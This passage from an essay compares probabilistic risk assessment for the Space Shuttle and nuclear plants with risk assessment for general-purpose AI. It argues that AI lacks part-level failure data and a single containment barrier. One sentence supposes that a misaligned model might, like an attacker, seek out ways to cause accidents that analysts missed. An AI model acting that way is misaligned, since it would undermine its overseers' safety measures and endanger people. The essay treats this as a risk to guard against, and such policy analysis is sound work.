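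Risk estimates can contain large errors and still rank risks correctly if the errors are fairly uniform. Suppose an analyst rates three weaknesses at 10, 5 and 1, and every figure is four times too low. The worst weakness still gets fixed first. But if only the 1 is wrong and should be 20, the analyst fixes the two lesser problems and leaves the worst. That is roughly what happened with the O-rings and the foam. Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights. The largest improvements came in steps after the accidents, when the main causes had become obvious. She still recommends PRA for finding the main sources of risk early, and it may well do that if people act on it.

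### What AI developers don't have

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI differs from Challenger only in degree. It points out that NASA had no large statistical trials of the Shuttle either, and that decision-makers must work with contested probabilities drawn from experts. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to wait for objective figures, but the difference in degree is very large. Feynman had data from thousands of rocket flights, and Rasmussen's team had failure records for individual valves and pumps. A neural network has no such parts. Unlike valves, attackers also look for ways to cause accidents that the analyst missed, and a misaligned model might too.

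Nuclear analysts also knew they were trying to prevent a core melt, even though they missed some of the ways one could happen. A containment building works against a melted core more or less regardless of the cause. A developer of general-purpose AI can build barriers against particular harms or limit what a system can access, but it has no single barrier that would contain every bad outcome.

The fixes also lasted. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a new rocket's chance of failure halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure once it appeared. Minor faults show up faster in AI, since a popular model gets more use in a day than any rocket does in its lifetime. However, developers replace their models every few months. Some lessons carry over, as they did to Delta, but the new model may have abilities that the old fixes don't address.

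Finally, both industries were able to continue after their disasters and learn from them. NASA redesigned the Shuttle's solid rockets after Challenger, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the changes cut the chance of losing a crew by about 40%. AI developers can also learn from incidents of that size, but not from an irreversible catastrophe.
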